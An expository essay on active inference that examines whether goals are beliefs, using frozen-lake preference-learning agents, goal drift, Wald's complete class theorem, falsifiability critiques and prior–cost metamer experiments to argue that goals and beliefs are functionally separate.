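An expectation can be too firm to revise without being a goal. A passenger may be certain that her plane is going to crash, and no amount of smooth flight or other evidence will change her mind. Yet she hopes to be wrong and isn't trying to bring the plane down.

A passenger who expects her plane to crash doesn't try to crash it. She may expect even more firmly to survive, but a better explanation is that only some predictions are connected to movement. A prediction about signals from the arm can set off a reflex, whereas a prediction about the plane can't set off anything directly. Firmness alone doesn't explain the difference, because a passenger slightly more certain of the crash than of her own survival still wouldn't head for the cockpit. On this account, whether a prediction works as a goal depends on its connections, and its firmness only determines how strongly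 a connected prediction drives movement. Junker and colleagues similarly write that the direction of fit of a probability distribution depends on the decision-making system it belongs to.

Goals don't have to be firm either. A mouse with preferred probabilities of 0.6 for food and 0.4 for no food has only a mild preference, and its C matrix has low precision in the ordinary sense that the probabilities are spread out. The preference is still a goal, because the mouse uses it to compare plans and doesn't change it when the barn turns out to be empty. If the walker let a thousand cold signals weaken her expectation of 37 degrees, that expectation would be a belief, though a very confident one.

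An expectation can be immune to evidence and still be a belief, as the passenger's fear is. Her fear is a belief because she uses it to predict what will happen if she flies, and it will probably make her take the train next time. Someone who had the same expectation as a goal would use it to judge the results of each plan, and would buy another plane ticket. In the mouse's model, the fear would be in B, which predicts the results of actions, and the goal would be in C.

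A simple device can have this division too. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 compares its reading with the setting and turns on the heating, and the reading stays accurate throughout. If it combined the two numbers as the walker does, with the setting 99 times more precise, it would estimate the room at 19.98 degrees, which would be less accurate and would not improve the heating. The optimistic theory is therefore most plausible for systems like the reflexes that move an arm, where a false prediction can serve as a command and does little harm because other parts of the brain keep track of where the arm is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that the evidence rules out a brain in which no level does.

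## What happens when an agent learns its own preferences?

The agent that preferred red kept that preference in a blue world because it had no rule for changing matrix C. But if a preference is a prior belief, the agent should revise it from experience, as the farmer revised a belief about the soil. A few researchers have built agents that do this.

### Preferences as counts

The method uses the same kind of counting by which an agent learns A and B. For each possible outcome $i$, the agent stores a number $c_i$, and its preferred probability for that outcome is the number's share of the total:

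$$p(o=i\mid C)=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Each time the agent observes outcome $i$, it adds a learning rate, $\alpha$, to the count $c_i$. The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions. With a learning rate of 1, this update follows Bayes' rule exactly.

An agent moves on a frozen lake that has a Frisbee, which its designers intend as the goal, and a hole. It starts with a count of 1 for each, so its preferences are even. Over ten episodes it reaches the Frisbee twice and falls into the hole eight times. The counts are now 3 and 9, so the preferences are 3/12 = 0.25 for the Frisbee and 9/12 = 0.75 for the hole. A route certain to reach the Frisbee has a risk of $\ln(1/0.25)$, or 1.39, and a route certain to reach the hole has a risk of 0.29. If the agent has nothing left to learn about the lake, it chooses the hole with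 probability 0.75 under the softmax, or 0.996 if the inverse temperature is 5.

Nothing about the hole made it attractive. An agent that picked a route at random each time and learned nothing would have only a 5 per cent chance of eight or more falls in ten. If it updates its preferences after every episode, each fall makes the next more likely, and the chance rises to 27 per cent. This is the process called Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn holding one red ball and one blue, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of red eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a higher inverse temperature, the agent ends up seeking one of the two outcomes almost exclusively, and which one depends on chance in the early episodes.

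The rule treats every outcome as a sample from the agent's preferences. This would be sensible if the agent always got what it wanted, but an agent that often fails will count its failures as evidence of what it prefers.

### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston tested this in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2021) on a lake of nine tiles. The agent starts in one corner and has at most 15 steps per episode. A Frisbee is on one of two tiles and a hole is on the other, and an agent that reaches either can't leave. The agents began without preferences, and the researchers switched on the kinds of learning in stages.

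In the first version, the agent could learn what it would observe on each tile but not what to prefer. This version ran 15 times. On its first trip, the agent covered new tiles without going back over old ones, and in later episodes it took new routes.

In the next version, the agent could learn preferences but not the layout. It started with a count of 1 for each kind of score (positive, negative or neutral), and the paper reports ten runs for each of two kinds of outcome. Some agents came across the hole first, kept observing it because they couldn't get out, and learned to prefer it. Others learned to prefer the Frisbee in the same way. The agents kept separate counts for each time step, and in the examples both kinds of agent had a strict preference by the fourth step. The paper illustrates each kind with a single trial, so it shows that hole-seekers can arise but not how common they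 are.

In the last version, which they also ran ten times, the agent could learn both. It explored at first, because every tile it visited reduced its uncertainty. After five trials it went straight to the hole. (A later paragraph describes learned preferences that favour the goal, with reference to the same results, so this version is harder to interpret than the others.)

Friston and his co-authors count the hole-seekers as successes, because they think an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up. They agree that when a designer has a reward in mind, it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". But a designer may know too little about a task to say which outcomes are good, or the right preferences may change over time, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has nothing to learn from if there is no reward.

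This answers the complaint that the agent learned the wrong goal, because nobody had given it a right one. They also make the more ambitious claim that the outcomes an agent can achieve are the ones that keep it viable. This is partly true of animals. Any animal that is still alive has spent its life at body temperatures it could survive, so its most common temperature is a fair guide to the one it should seek. The agent on the lake starts again after each fall, so its observations are not limited to outcomes it could survive. Even for an animal the guide is crude, because a mouse that has survived a hard winter has mostly observed hunger, which it should not seek.

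### Preferences and exploration

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger version of the method, called Pepper. A neural network first learned to predict images of the agent's surroundings. The researchers then froze the network, so that any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. After each episode, the agent added to its counts, either for the internal states the network had used to represent the agent's situation or for the kinds of tile the agent had seen.

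A Pepper agent plans with a preference distribution drawn at random from the Dirichlet distribution instead of using the average. With counts of 3 and 9, the drawn preference for the hole averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With counts of 30 and 90, the average is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.04. The agent's preferences therefore vary somewhat from one plan to the next when it has little experience, and become more consistent as its counts grow.

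The main test used a larger frozen lake with no reward. Ten agents each had 50 episodes of 50 steps, and the map either stayed the same or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps. Exploration was measured by the *Hausdorff distance* between an agent's paths in different episodes, which is the furthest that any point on one path lies from the nearest point on the other. An agent that repeats similar paths therefore scores low.

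When the lake's map never changed, agents that learned preferences over internal states stayed within a small area and grew increasingly confident that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they became repetitive again, going to whichever of the two locations they had learned to prefer was nearer to where they started.

Sajid and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which agents satisfy their preferences when the world is predictable and explore when it isn't. The comparison with the unchanging lake is weaker than it looks, because agents on that lake always started from the same tile, while agents on the changing lakes started from varied tiles. Different starting points make paths differ even if the agent isn't exploring more. A control agent that couldn't learn preferences also changed its behaviour as the lake became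 less predictable, since it was still trying to resolve its uncertainty. The fall in exploration when the map changed at every step is better evidence that the learned preferences mattered, because those agents also started from varied tiles.

Agents that learned preferences over kinds of tile mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, which covered most of the map, although some preferred a special "sub-goal" tile. How much the map changed had no clear effect on their preferences. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to there being only four kinds of tile outcome, compared with 64 categories of internal state.

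They also ran three agents in a simulated three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The agents learned to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. This is close to the dark room, except that these agents stayed because they had learned to prefer the grey they had seen so often, rather than to avoid surprise as such.

### The spaghetti eater

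Junker and colleagues object to this account of learning with a story about a diner who spends a long time in an Italian village with one restaurant. The diner can't read the menu and doesn't know what it likes. At first it orders something different every night, which is a good way to find out what the kitchen serves. Then it begins to learn its preferences by ordering at random and keeping a tally. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it orders spaghetti more often, which adds to the tally. Eventually it concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

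One problem is that this diner ignores how its food tastes. People can tell from a single bite that they like one dish and dislike another, and they don't need repeated exposure to pain to want to avoid it. They also tire of food they have too often, whereas the diner's preference only gets stronger.

Junker and colleagues' other objection is that the diner's preferences and expectations will converge. Both are probability distributions, and the diner updates both by the same rule from the same evidence. Suppose there are ten dishes, each with a starting count of 1, and the diner has eaten 100 dinners since it began the tally, 40 of them spaghetti. Its preferred probability of spaghetti is 41/110, or 0.37. If it forecasts tomorrow's dinner from the same tally, the forecast is also 0.37, and the two numbers will be equal every evening. It is hard to see how such a diner could come to like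 one dish and expect another.

Only the diner's overall forecast of its own dinners converges with its preference. Matrix B still encodes the belief that ordering risotto brings risotto, however much spaghetti the diner has eaten, and the diner needs that belief to order what it wants. The diner stores its preferences separately from its other beliefs, but the experience that changes the forecast also changes the preference, so it lacks full functional separation. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma, which resembles Klein's dilemma about predictions that have to be both firm and revisable. If preferences follow the same evidence as other beliefs, the agent can't revise its desires independently. If they don't, the theory needs a second learning rule, and the agent effectively has desires.

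The defence that appeals to settings without a reward is weaker here. Neither the diner nor a person visiting the village for the first time is given a reward, but the person still learns to prefer the risotto after trying both. An account of how people acquire preferences has to explain that. The defence works better for designers who want an agent to settle into some stable routine and don't mind which.

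### Goal drift

In this setting, *goal drift* is a change in the agent's preferences caused by evidence about how the world behaves, rather than by anything relevant to which outcomes are worth having.

Suppose the designers give the agent on the lake a preference of 0.9 for the Frisbee and 0.1 for the hole, stored as counts of 9 and 1. The ice is so slippery that the agent falls into the hole eight times in ten, whatever it does. This is a fact about the ice, so it belongs in matrix B. An agent with fixed preferences learns it there and keeps its preference of 0.9 for the Frisbee. An agent that learns its preferences also adds each outcome to its counts in C, and after 1,000 episodes its preferred probability for the Frisbee drops from 0.9 to 0.21.

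The difference wouldn't show while the ice stayed slippery, because neither agent could control where it ended up. If someone spread grit on the ice so that the agents could go where they liked, the first would head for the Frisbee with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.21.

The drifting agent would not be able to tell from its own calculations that anything had gone wrong. At the start, its outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 were far from its preferences, and the risk was 1.36. By the end the risk is almost zero, though the agent still falls in just as often. It has reduced the mismatch between what it wants and what it gets by changing what it wants, so its preferences now have the direction of fit of a belief.

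If an agent gives up on the Frisbee because it has learned that the ice is slippery, its preferences haven't drifted, provided it would try again once the ice improved. If someone stops wanting a food after eating it, that isn't drift either, because the taste is evidence about whether the food is worth having.

### What stops the drift

The designer can prevent or slow this kind of drift in several ways. The table shows the preferred probability for the Frisbee on the slippery lake when the agent succeeds in two of every ten episodes.

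| Design | At the start | After 10 episodes | After 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Counts of 9 and 1, learning rate 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Counts of 9 and 1, learning rate 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Counts of 900 and 100, learning rate 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

If an agent's preferences are fixed, they can't drift, but the agent can still adapt to changes in the world. In another experiment, Friston and his co-authors gave agents a strong fixed preference for the Frisbee and swapped the positions of the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. The active inference agent recovered within one episode of each swap and averaged 98.9 points out of 100, while three reinforcement learning agents averaged between 64 and 66. The comparison favors active inference because its model already contained both possible layouts, and the researchers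 accept that a reinforcement learning agent with a richer model might do as well. The experiment still shows that an agent can change its beliefs about where the Frisbee is while its preference for the Frisbee stays fixed.

The drawback is that the designer has to get the preferences right. When the same researchers penalised the hole but gave no preference for the Frisbee, the agents avoided both tiles where the hole might be and used up all 15 steps without reaching the Frisbee. Torresan and colleagues compare choosing preferences to designing a reward function. A fixed preference has the same weakness as a fixed reward, since the agent can't correct a designer's mistake. The researchers left Dirichlet learning for future work.

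**A separate rule for updating preferences** lets the agent learn what it likes without learning to like whatever happens. Reinforcement learning offers a simple one. The diner could keep a score for each dish and move it part of the way towards how much it enjoyed the latest plate:

$$U\leftarrow U+\eta\,(\text{enjoyment}-U)$$

Suppose every score starts at 5, the rate $\eta$ is 0.5, and the diner's enjoyment is 6 out of 10 for spaghetti and 9 for risotto. After a hundred plates of spaghetti, the spaghetti score is 6. After one plate of risotto, the risotto score is 7, so the diner prefers risotto, even though it would correctly say that it has eaten far more spaghetti. If the diner grew tired of risotto, its enjoyment would fall, and the score would then fall too.

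Junker and colleagues favour a rule of this general kind, though they leave the details open. They argue that active inference could borrow one if its theorists gave up trying to explain the whole mind with prior beliefs and Bayesian updating. The designer of an artificial agent also has to supply the signal of enjoyment, so the agent still has a fixed goal, now set by whatever decides how enjoyable outcomes are instead of by the outcomes themselves. A badly designed signal will teach the agent bad preferences.

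Slower learning only delays the change in preference. On the slippery lake, with a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for the Frisbee is still 0.84 after ten episodes but falls to 0.26 after 1,000. Starting with larger counts has the same effect, because the speed of the change depends on the size of each update relative to the existing counts. In both cases the preference would eventually reach 0.2, the rate at which the agent gets the Frisbee. A slow learner also takes longer to pick up a preference it ought to have, and could never learn from one bite.

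Sajid and colleagues also tried a version of Pepper in which five agents kept only the preferences they had learned in the last five episodes. These agents could unlearn a preference, and even on an unchanging lake one internal state gradually replaced another as the favourite. Early luck no longer fixed an agent's goals permanently, but the goals didn't settle, and the agents kept exploring. On the slippery lake, agents with such a short memory would lose the designers' original preference for the Frisbee within a few episodes.

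Sajid and colleagues say that the designer of a reward-free agent gives up control over its behaviour, and that Pepper would be unsuitable for applications such as self-driving cars unless it first acquired precise preferences under supervision. Supervision changes which outcomes the agent counts, much as Shin and colleagues' agents learned their preferences from an expert's observations instead of their own. The agent's preferences will start to drift again, however slowly, if it keeps counting after the supervisor leaves. Freezing the counts would stop slippery ice from changing those preferences, but it would also stop the agent from learning any preferences its supervisor didn't show it.

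## Can any behaviour be described as Bayes-optimal?

The agent that learned to prefer the hole on the frozen lake acted optimally given that preference. Some advocates of active inference go further and claim that any behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs. This seems to support the view that goals are only beliefs, because a modeller could apparently explain any behaviour by finding suitable beliefs, without adding separate goals. The claim rests on the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

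### Loss, risk and admissible rules

A walker hears a forecast each morning, either "rain" or "dry", and decides whether to take an umbrella. The forecast is right four times in five on both wet and dry days. A *decision rule* gives an action for every observation, so with two forecasts and two actions there are four rules. A *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state of the world, like a utility with the sign reversed. Suppose that leaving the umbrella at home on a wet day has a loss of 1, carrying it on a dry day also has a loss of 1, and the other two combinations have a loss of 0.

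The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss there. The risk term of expected free energy is a different quantity, which compares predicted outcomes with preferred ones. A walker who follows the forecast gets soaked on a fifth of wet days, so that rule's risk in rain is 0.2.

| Rule | Risk on a wet day | Risk on a dry day | Best if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 | 0.8 or more |
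| Follow the forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Never take the umbrella | 1 | 0 | 0.2 or less |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

A rule is *inadmissible* if another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Doing the opposite of the forecast is inadmissible, because following the forecast is better in both kinds of weather. The other three rules are *admissible*. Even always taking the umbrella is admissible, because it is the only rule that never leaves you soaked.

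So far the walker hasn't needed a prior probability of rain. Once she has one, she can use it to average each rule's two risks, and the rule with the lowest average is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior. (Statisticians call it a "Bayes rule", which is different from the formula called Bayes' rule.) The last column of the table gives the priors for which each rule is Bayes-optimal.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under some conditions, for every decision rule there is a Bayes-optimal rule whose risk is no higher in any state. If the original rule is admissible, the Bayes-optimal rule can't have lower risk in any state, so the two have the same risks. Under these conditions, every admissible rule is therefore Bayes-optimal for some prior.

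### Finding the prior

We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk on wet days on the horizontal axis and its risk on dry days on the vertical axis. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between two rules gives a point on the straight line between them. The points for all possible rules, including those that use coins, therefore fill a four-sided shape, called the *risk set*, whose corners are the rules in the table. Better rules lie lower and further to the left, and the admissible ones make up the lower-left edge, which runs from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0).

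If the probability of rain is $p$, all the rules with the same average risk $k$ lie on a straight line:

$$p\,x+(1-p)\,y=k$$

where $x$ is the risk on wet days and $y$ the risk on dry days. To find the best rule for a given prior, slide this line down and to the left until it is about to leave the risk set. With $p=0.5$, the last point it touches is (0.2, 0.2), which is following the forecast.

The theorem goes in the other direction, from the rule to the prior. Suppose the walker tosses a fair coin to choose between always taking the umbrella and following the forecast. This rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.6, and no rule is better in both states. Because the risk set has no dents, there is a straight line through the point for this rule, a *supporting line*, with the whole risk set on one side and every point that would be better in both states on the other. The line never slopes upwards, so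 its equation has two non-negative weights, which we can scale to add up to 1 and use as the prior. Here the line is $0.8x+0.2y=0.2$, so the rule is Bayes-optimal for a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.8.

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) applies the same geometry to problems with many states. Its version requires the risk set to include its lower boundary, since otherwise there might be better and better rules but no best one.

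### Where the theorem needs help

Wald described his regularity conditions as weak, but *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) calls them "quite strong". It also notes that Bayes-optimal rules generally don't include all the admissible ones when the range of possibilities is unbounded.

For example, suppose the hill walker's rule is to believe the thermometer, and her loss is the square of her error in estimating her temperature. The rule is admissible, but any prior would pull her estimate away from the reading. If she expects 37 degrees, with a hundredth of the thermometer's precision, a reading of 35 gives an estimate of 35.02. Vaguer priors bring the estimate as close to 35 as we like, but none gives exactly 35. Wald dealt with such cases by adding the limits of Bayes-optimal rules to the class. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) accordingly states that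 every admissible rule is either Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), the statistician Lucien Le Cam later removed several of Wald's other requirements, including that the loss be bounded.

A single prior can also leave some of an agent's behaviour unexplained. Someone tosses a coin three times and estimates its chance of landing heads by the proportion of heads. After three heads, the estimate is 1. A prior that allowed for ordinary coins would give a lower estimate, so the prior must allow only two-headed and two-tailed coins. Under that prior, a mixed result has probability zero, so a second prior is needed to explain the estimates after mixed results. *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces* (Brown, 1981) describes the admissible rules by a stepwise procedure of this kind, which finds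 Bayes-optimal rules for a modified version of the problem at each step.

A behaviour can also be Bayes-optimal under an extreme prior and still be inadmissible. Suppose the forecaster never says "dry" before a wet day. Following the forecast then avoids every soaking and sometimes saves carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so always taking the umbrella is inadmissible. But a walker who is certain of rain expects to lose nothing by always taking it. *Bayes with No Shame* proves that, with a finite number of states, every Bayes-optimal behaviour is admissible if the prior gives each state a nonzero probability.

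### The free-energy version

*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) and *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) both state the theorem for admissible rules. But *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) says that "for any pair of behaviours and preferences, there are some priors" that make the behaviour Bayes-optimal. This claim is false because it omits the restriction to admissible rules.

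Suppose the walker's umbrella has a large hole in it. If she takes it, her loss is 2 on a wet day, when she is soaked and has to carry it, and 1 on a dry day. If she leaves it, her loss is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day. If the probability of rain is $p$, her expected loss is $1+p$ for taking it and $p$ for leaving it. Taking it is worse by 1 for every $p$, so no prior over the weather makes it optimal.

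A modeller could defend the claim by changing the loss. Perhaps the umbrella belonged to her grandfather, and carrying it is worth 2 to her. Taking it is then optimal for every prior. But the modeller could make any behaviour optimal this way, for example with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does. If any loss is allowed, the claim is true of everyone, so we learn nothing about the walker from it.

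The modeller could also add states. For example, a friend may have mended the umbrella, in which case taking it on a wet day incurs no loss. If the walker thinks it more likely than not that both the day will be wet and the umbrella has been mended, she should take it. Similarly, doing the opposite of the forecast makes sense to someone who thinks the forecaster has mixed up the two announcements.

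The more possibilities the modeller allows, the less the theorem rules out. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves this for a policymaker deciding, from a noisy estimate, whether to adopt a treatment. If enough data would reveal the treatment's effect, the only sensible rules adopt it when the estimate is above some threshold, because any other rule can be improved on. But if some doubt about the effect would remain however much data came in, every rule is admissible, "regardless how eccentric it may appear".

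Friston and colleagues may have meant "priors" to include beliefs about what actions do. Their claim would then be close to true, because whatever an agent does, it could believe that its action will bring about its favourite outcome. But the claim would also be nearly as uninformative as it is when the loss function can be chosen freely.

Isomura and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't specify the generative model. They assume that a network's activity and the changes in its connections reduce the same cost function, derive a specific generative model for one class of simple networks, and test these networks on simulated mazes. A network's behaviour is Bayes-optimal for its priors, but it will be biased if those priors don't match its surroundings, so a Bayes-optimal agent can still do badly.

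### Odds and costs

For a sound umbrella, the walker's decision depends on three ratios. She should take it when

$$\frac{p(\text{rain})}{p(\text{dry})}\times\frac{p(\text{forecast}\mid\text{rain})}{p(\text{forecast}\mid\text{dry})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a soaking}}{\text{cost of carrying it for nothing}}>1$$

The first ratio is her prior odds of rain. The second is the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely this forecast is before a wet day than before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two gives her odds of rain after hearing the forecast. Only the third ratio involves her goals.

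Nora gives rain a probability of 0.5, so her prior odds are 1, and she minds getting soaked as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Leo gives rain a probability of 0.2, so his prior odds are 1/4, but he minds getting soaked four times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing.

| Strength of the forecast | Nora's probability of rain | Leo's probability of rain | Product of the three ratios, for both | What both do |
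|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1/4 | Leave it |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1/2 | Leave it |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | Take it |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4 | Take it |

Nora's and Leo's beliefs differ after every forecast, but they never act differently. Someone with odds of 1/100 and a cost ratio of 100 would also act as they do. However many mornings an observer watches, they can learn only the product of the odds and the cost ratio from these choices. The observer saw only one decision from Ines and Tom, the neighbours who both left their umbrellas at home, and more decisions would have made them easier to tell apart. With Nora and Leo, more decisions of the same kind don't help, so the observer needs an experiment that changes the odds or the costs separately.

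Friston, Adams and Montague call this a "redundancy between cost functions and priors" and use it to replace the cost function with a prior belief about where the agent will end up. They tested this on the car in the valley. The simulated agent already knew how the car moved, and believed that after 16 steps it would be stationary at the goal. From these beliefs it inferred its own actions, and the car backed away from the goal and then drove up to it.

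The simulation shows that an agent can plan well without a cost function. But its model still stores the belief about the final position in a separate list from the beliefs about how the car moves, so the goal is formally separate from the other beliefs even though it is called a belief.

### Is the approach unfalsifiable?

If different combinations of priors and costs fit the same behaviour, a psychologist who finds that people act as a Bayesian model predicts may have learned very little. Bowers and Davis (2012) raised this objection to Bayesian theories of the mind in general in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*. They argued that modellers can alter the priors, likelihoods and utilities in many arbitrary ways until the model fits, which makes the model unfalsifiable. The result, in their view, is a mathematical just-so story that "can be used to explain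 almost any behavior as optimal".

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love warned against "Bayesian fundamentalism", which explains behaviour by what would be rational in the circumstances without asking how the mind produces it. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* later used a series of case studies to argue that the way modellers select tasks and models also weakens the evidence.

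How far the charge is justified depends on which parts of the model the modeller can choose. If the walker always does the same thing after the same forecast, there are 16 ways to respond to the four forecasts in the table. If the strength of each forecast is fixed, and the modeller can choose any prior odds and any cost ratio above zero, only five of these responses fit. This is because the walker takes the umbrella only when the forecast's strength passes a threshold, which can fall below all four forecasts, above them all, or in one of the three gaps. Someone who takes the umbrella when the strength is 2 but leaves it when the strength is 4 would refute the model. All 16 responses fit if the modeller can also choose how strong each forecast seems to the walker, or if the costs can be zero, because an agent that doesn't care about the weather is optimal whatever it does.

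So a Bayesian model with a free prior and a free cost ratio can still fail, and Bowers and Davis's objection is strongest against models whose likelihoods are also adjustable. But being able to fail is a low standard. The model that allows five responses predicts that people are sensitive to evidence in the right order, as do many simpler theories.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not tested the framework against specific alternatives. The second complaint is partly fair, since a flexible theory may still be the best one available, but flexibility makes it harder for a comparison to show that. Bowers and Davis answered that it isn't always clear what a Bayesian explanation adds to the statement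 that people perform nearly optimally. Their example was a model of reading by Dennis Norris, who co-wrote the paper they were answering.

Friston partly accepts this criticism. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), he, Da Costa and colleagues describe the free-energy principle as "(almost) tautological" and say that, as a piece of mathematics, it is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball but provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw. On their account, a researcher has a testable theory once they commit to a specific generative model of a specific creature.

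This is a reasonable division of labour, and other sciences work the same way. But if a model of one creature succeeds, that is evidence for the model and gives little support to the principle, which would have survived the model's failure. In physics, the ball's mass and the strength of gravity come from other measurements. A researcher who instead fits matrix C and the starting beliefs to the same choices the model is supposed to explain has committed to much less than the equations suggest.

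### Absorbing goals, or absorbing beliefs

The theorem does give some support to the idea that goals can be written as beliefs. If someone's behaviour is admissible, a modeller can account for it with a prior, and can often move part of a goal into that prior without changing any prediction about the same choices. For example, the modeller can describe Leo's aversion to rain as an extra expectation of rain, which gives him odds of 1 and a cost ratio of 1, like Nora.

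That version still has a cost ratio, however, and setting it to 1 assumes that Leo minds the two mistakes equally, which is a claim about his goals. The theorem also requires a loss, because admissibility is defined in terms of risk, which is expected loss. It assumes the formal separation of goals from beliefs, so it can hardly show that the separation is unnecessary.

The modeller could equally fix Leo's prior odds at 1 and move his optimism about the weather into his costs, giving him a cost ratio of 1. Someone who wanted to argue that beliefs are only goals could do the same for everyone and leave out their expectations of rain, but nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs about the weather.

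Another reason Friston, Adams and Montague prefer priors is that they think explaining behaviour by value is circular, since optimal behaviour maximises value, and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. The same objection applies to priors unless something other than the behaviour fixes them. They answer that agents expect to act in ways that reduce their uncertainty, and they use this to simulate eye movements when someone searches a picture. This explains looking well, but not why a mouse should want grain. They suggest that natural selection may shape an agent's models over longer periods, and it could presumably shape a utility function in the same way.

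*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* says that whether a Bayes-optimal description of a system's behaviour also fits its internal workings is a question that "cannot be answered", because the internal states are by definition hidden from an outside observer. This is right if the observer has only the behaviour, but the same passage mentions brain imaging and invasive procedures as ways of getting past the boundary that hides those states, and these give a researcher more evidence. If Leo keeps one record of how often it rains and another of how much he hates getting wet, his goals and beliefs are functionally separate, even though an observer couldn't tell this from when he carries an umbrella.

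## Which experiments can tell a goal from a belief?

Nora and Leo always act alike because each person's odds of rain multiplied by their cost ratio equals 1 (1 × 1 for Nora and 1/4 × 4 for Leo). Giving them both a new piece of information could make them act differently.

Suppose Nora and Leo learn from a source they trust that the odds of rain this week are 4. Neither has a reason to change how much a soaking matters, so Nora's product rises to 4 × 1 = 4 and Leo's to 4 × 4 = 16. Their neighbour Max has always behaved exactly as they do, but only out of habit. Over the years he has learned which forecasts call for an umbrella, and he has no record of the odds or the costs. His behaviour will keep matching a product of 1 until enough soakings have retrained him.

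| Strength of the forecast | Nora | Leo | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.5, leaves it | 2, takes it | 0.125, leaves it |
| 1/2 | 2, takes it | 8, takes it | 0.5, leaves it |
| 2 | 8, takes it | 32, takes it | 2, takes it |

A forecast of strength 1/2 now distinguishes Max from the other two, and a stronger forecast of dry weather, 1/8, distinguishes Nora from Leo. An experimenter could also have changed how bad each outcome was and left the odds alone. If, for both Nora and Leo, getting soaked became ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, Nora's product would be 10 and Leo's 2.5.

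The news has to give new odds that replace the old ones, because a walker can make that replacement only with a separate record of the odds. If Nora and Leo hear only that the odds have quadrupled, Nora's go from 1 to 4 and Leo's from 1/4 to 1, and both products become 4. A walker who stored only the product could make the same update by multiplying it by 4.

The experimenter also has to be sure nothing else changed. News of a terrible week might make Leo dread a soaking more, and his product would rise for two reasons.

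### Prior–cost metamers

People often do nearly as well as Bayesian theory predicts. They may do this by learning the prior and the cost separately and combining them, or by adjusting their responses through trial and error until they do well, as Max did. After enough practice, both kinds of learner behave the same way.

*Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) describes a way to tell a trial-and-error learner from one with separate models of the prior and the cost. Two combinations of prior and cost are *metamers* if the same policy is best for both, as it is for Nora's combination and Leo's. The experiments switched people from one combination to its metamer. A trial-and-error learner can keep the same policy after the switch, but a learner with separate models has to revise both and can make mistakes in the meantime.

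Suppose Nora moves to a warm, wet town where the odds of rain are 4 and a soaking is only a quarter as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. The best rule is the same as before, but she learns about the weather faster than about how little a soaking matters. Each day, on a logarithmic scale, her odds move half of the remaining distance to their new value, and her cost ratio moves a fifth of the remaining distance to its new value.

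| Days since the move | Odds | Cost ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.61 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 0.39 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

After a forecast of strength 0.6, Nora should leave the umbrella at home. She does so on the first day, takes it on the second and third days, and leaves it again from the fourth day on. If Max moved with her, he would leave it every time. Nora's temporary mistake shows that she has two records.

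The same method works when the answer is a quantity. Suppose someone has to reproduce time intervals that average 800 milliseconds, and her measurement of each interval is as precise as her prior. Her best estimate is halfway between the two, so she answers 850 to an interval that feels like 900. Now suppose the average rises to 1,000, which raises her estimate to 950, but the scoring changes to favour answers 100 milliseconds too short. Her best answer is still 850, and her best answers to all other intervals are also unchanged. If she learned the new average before the new scoring, she would answer 950 until she learned the scoring too.

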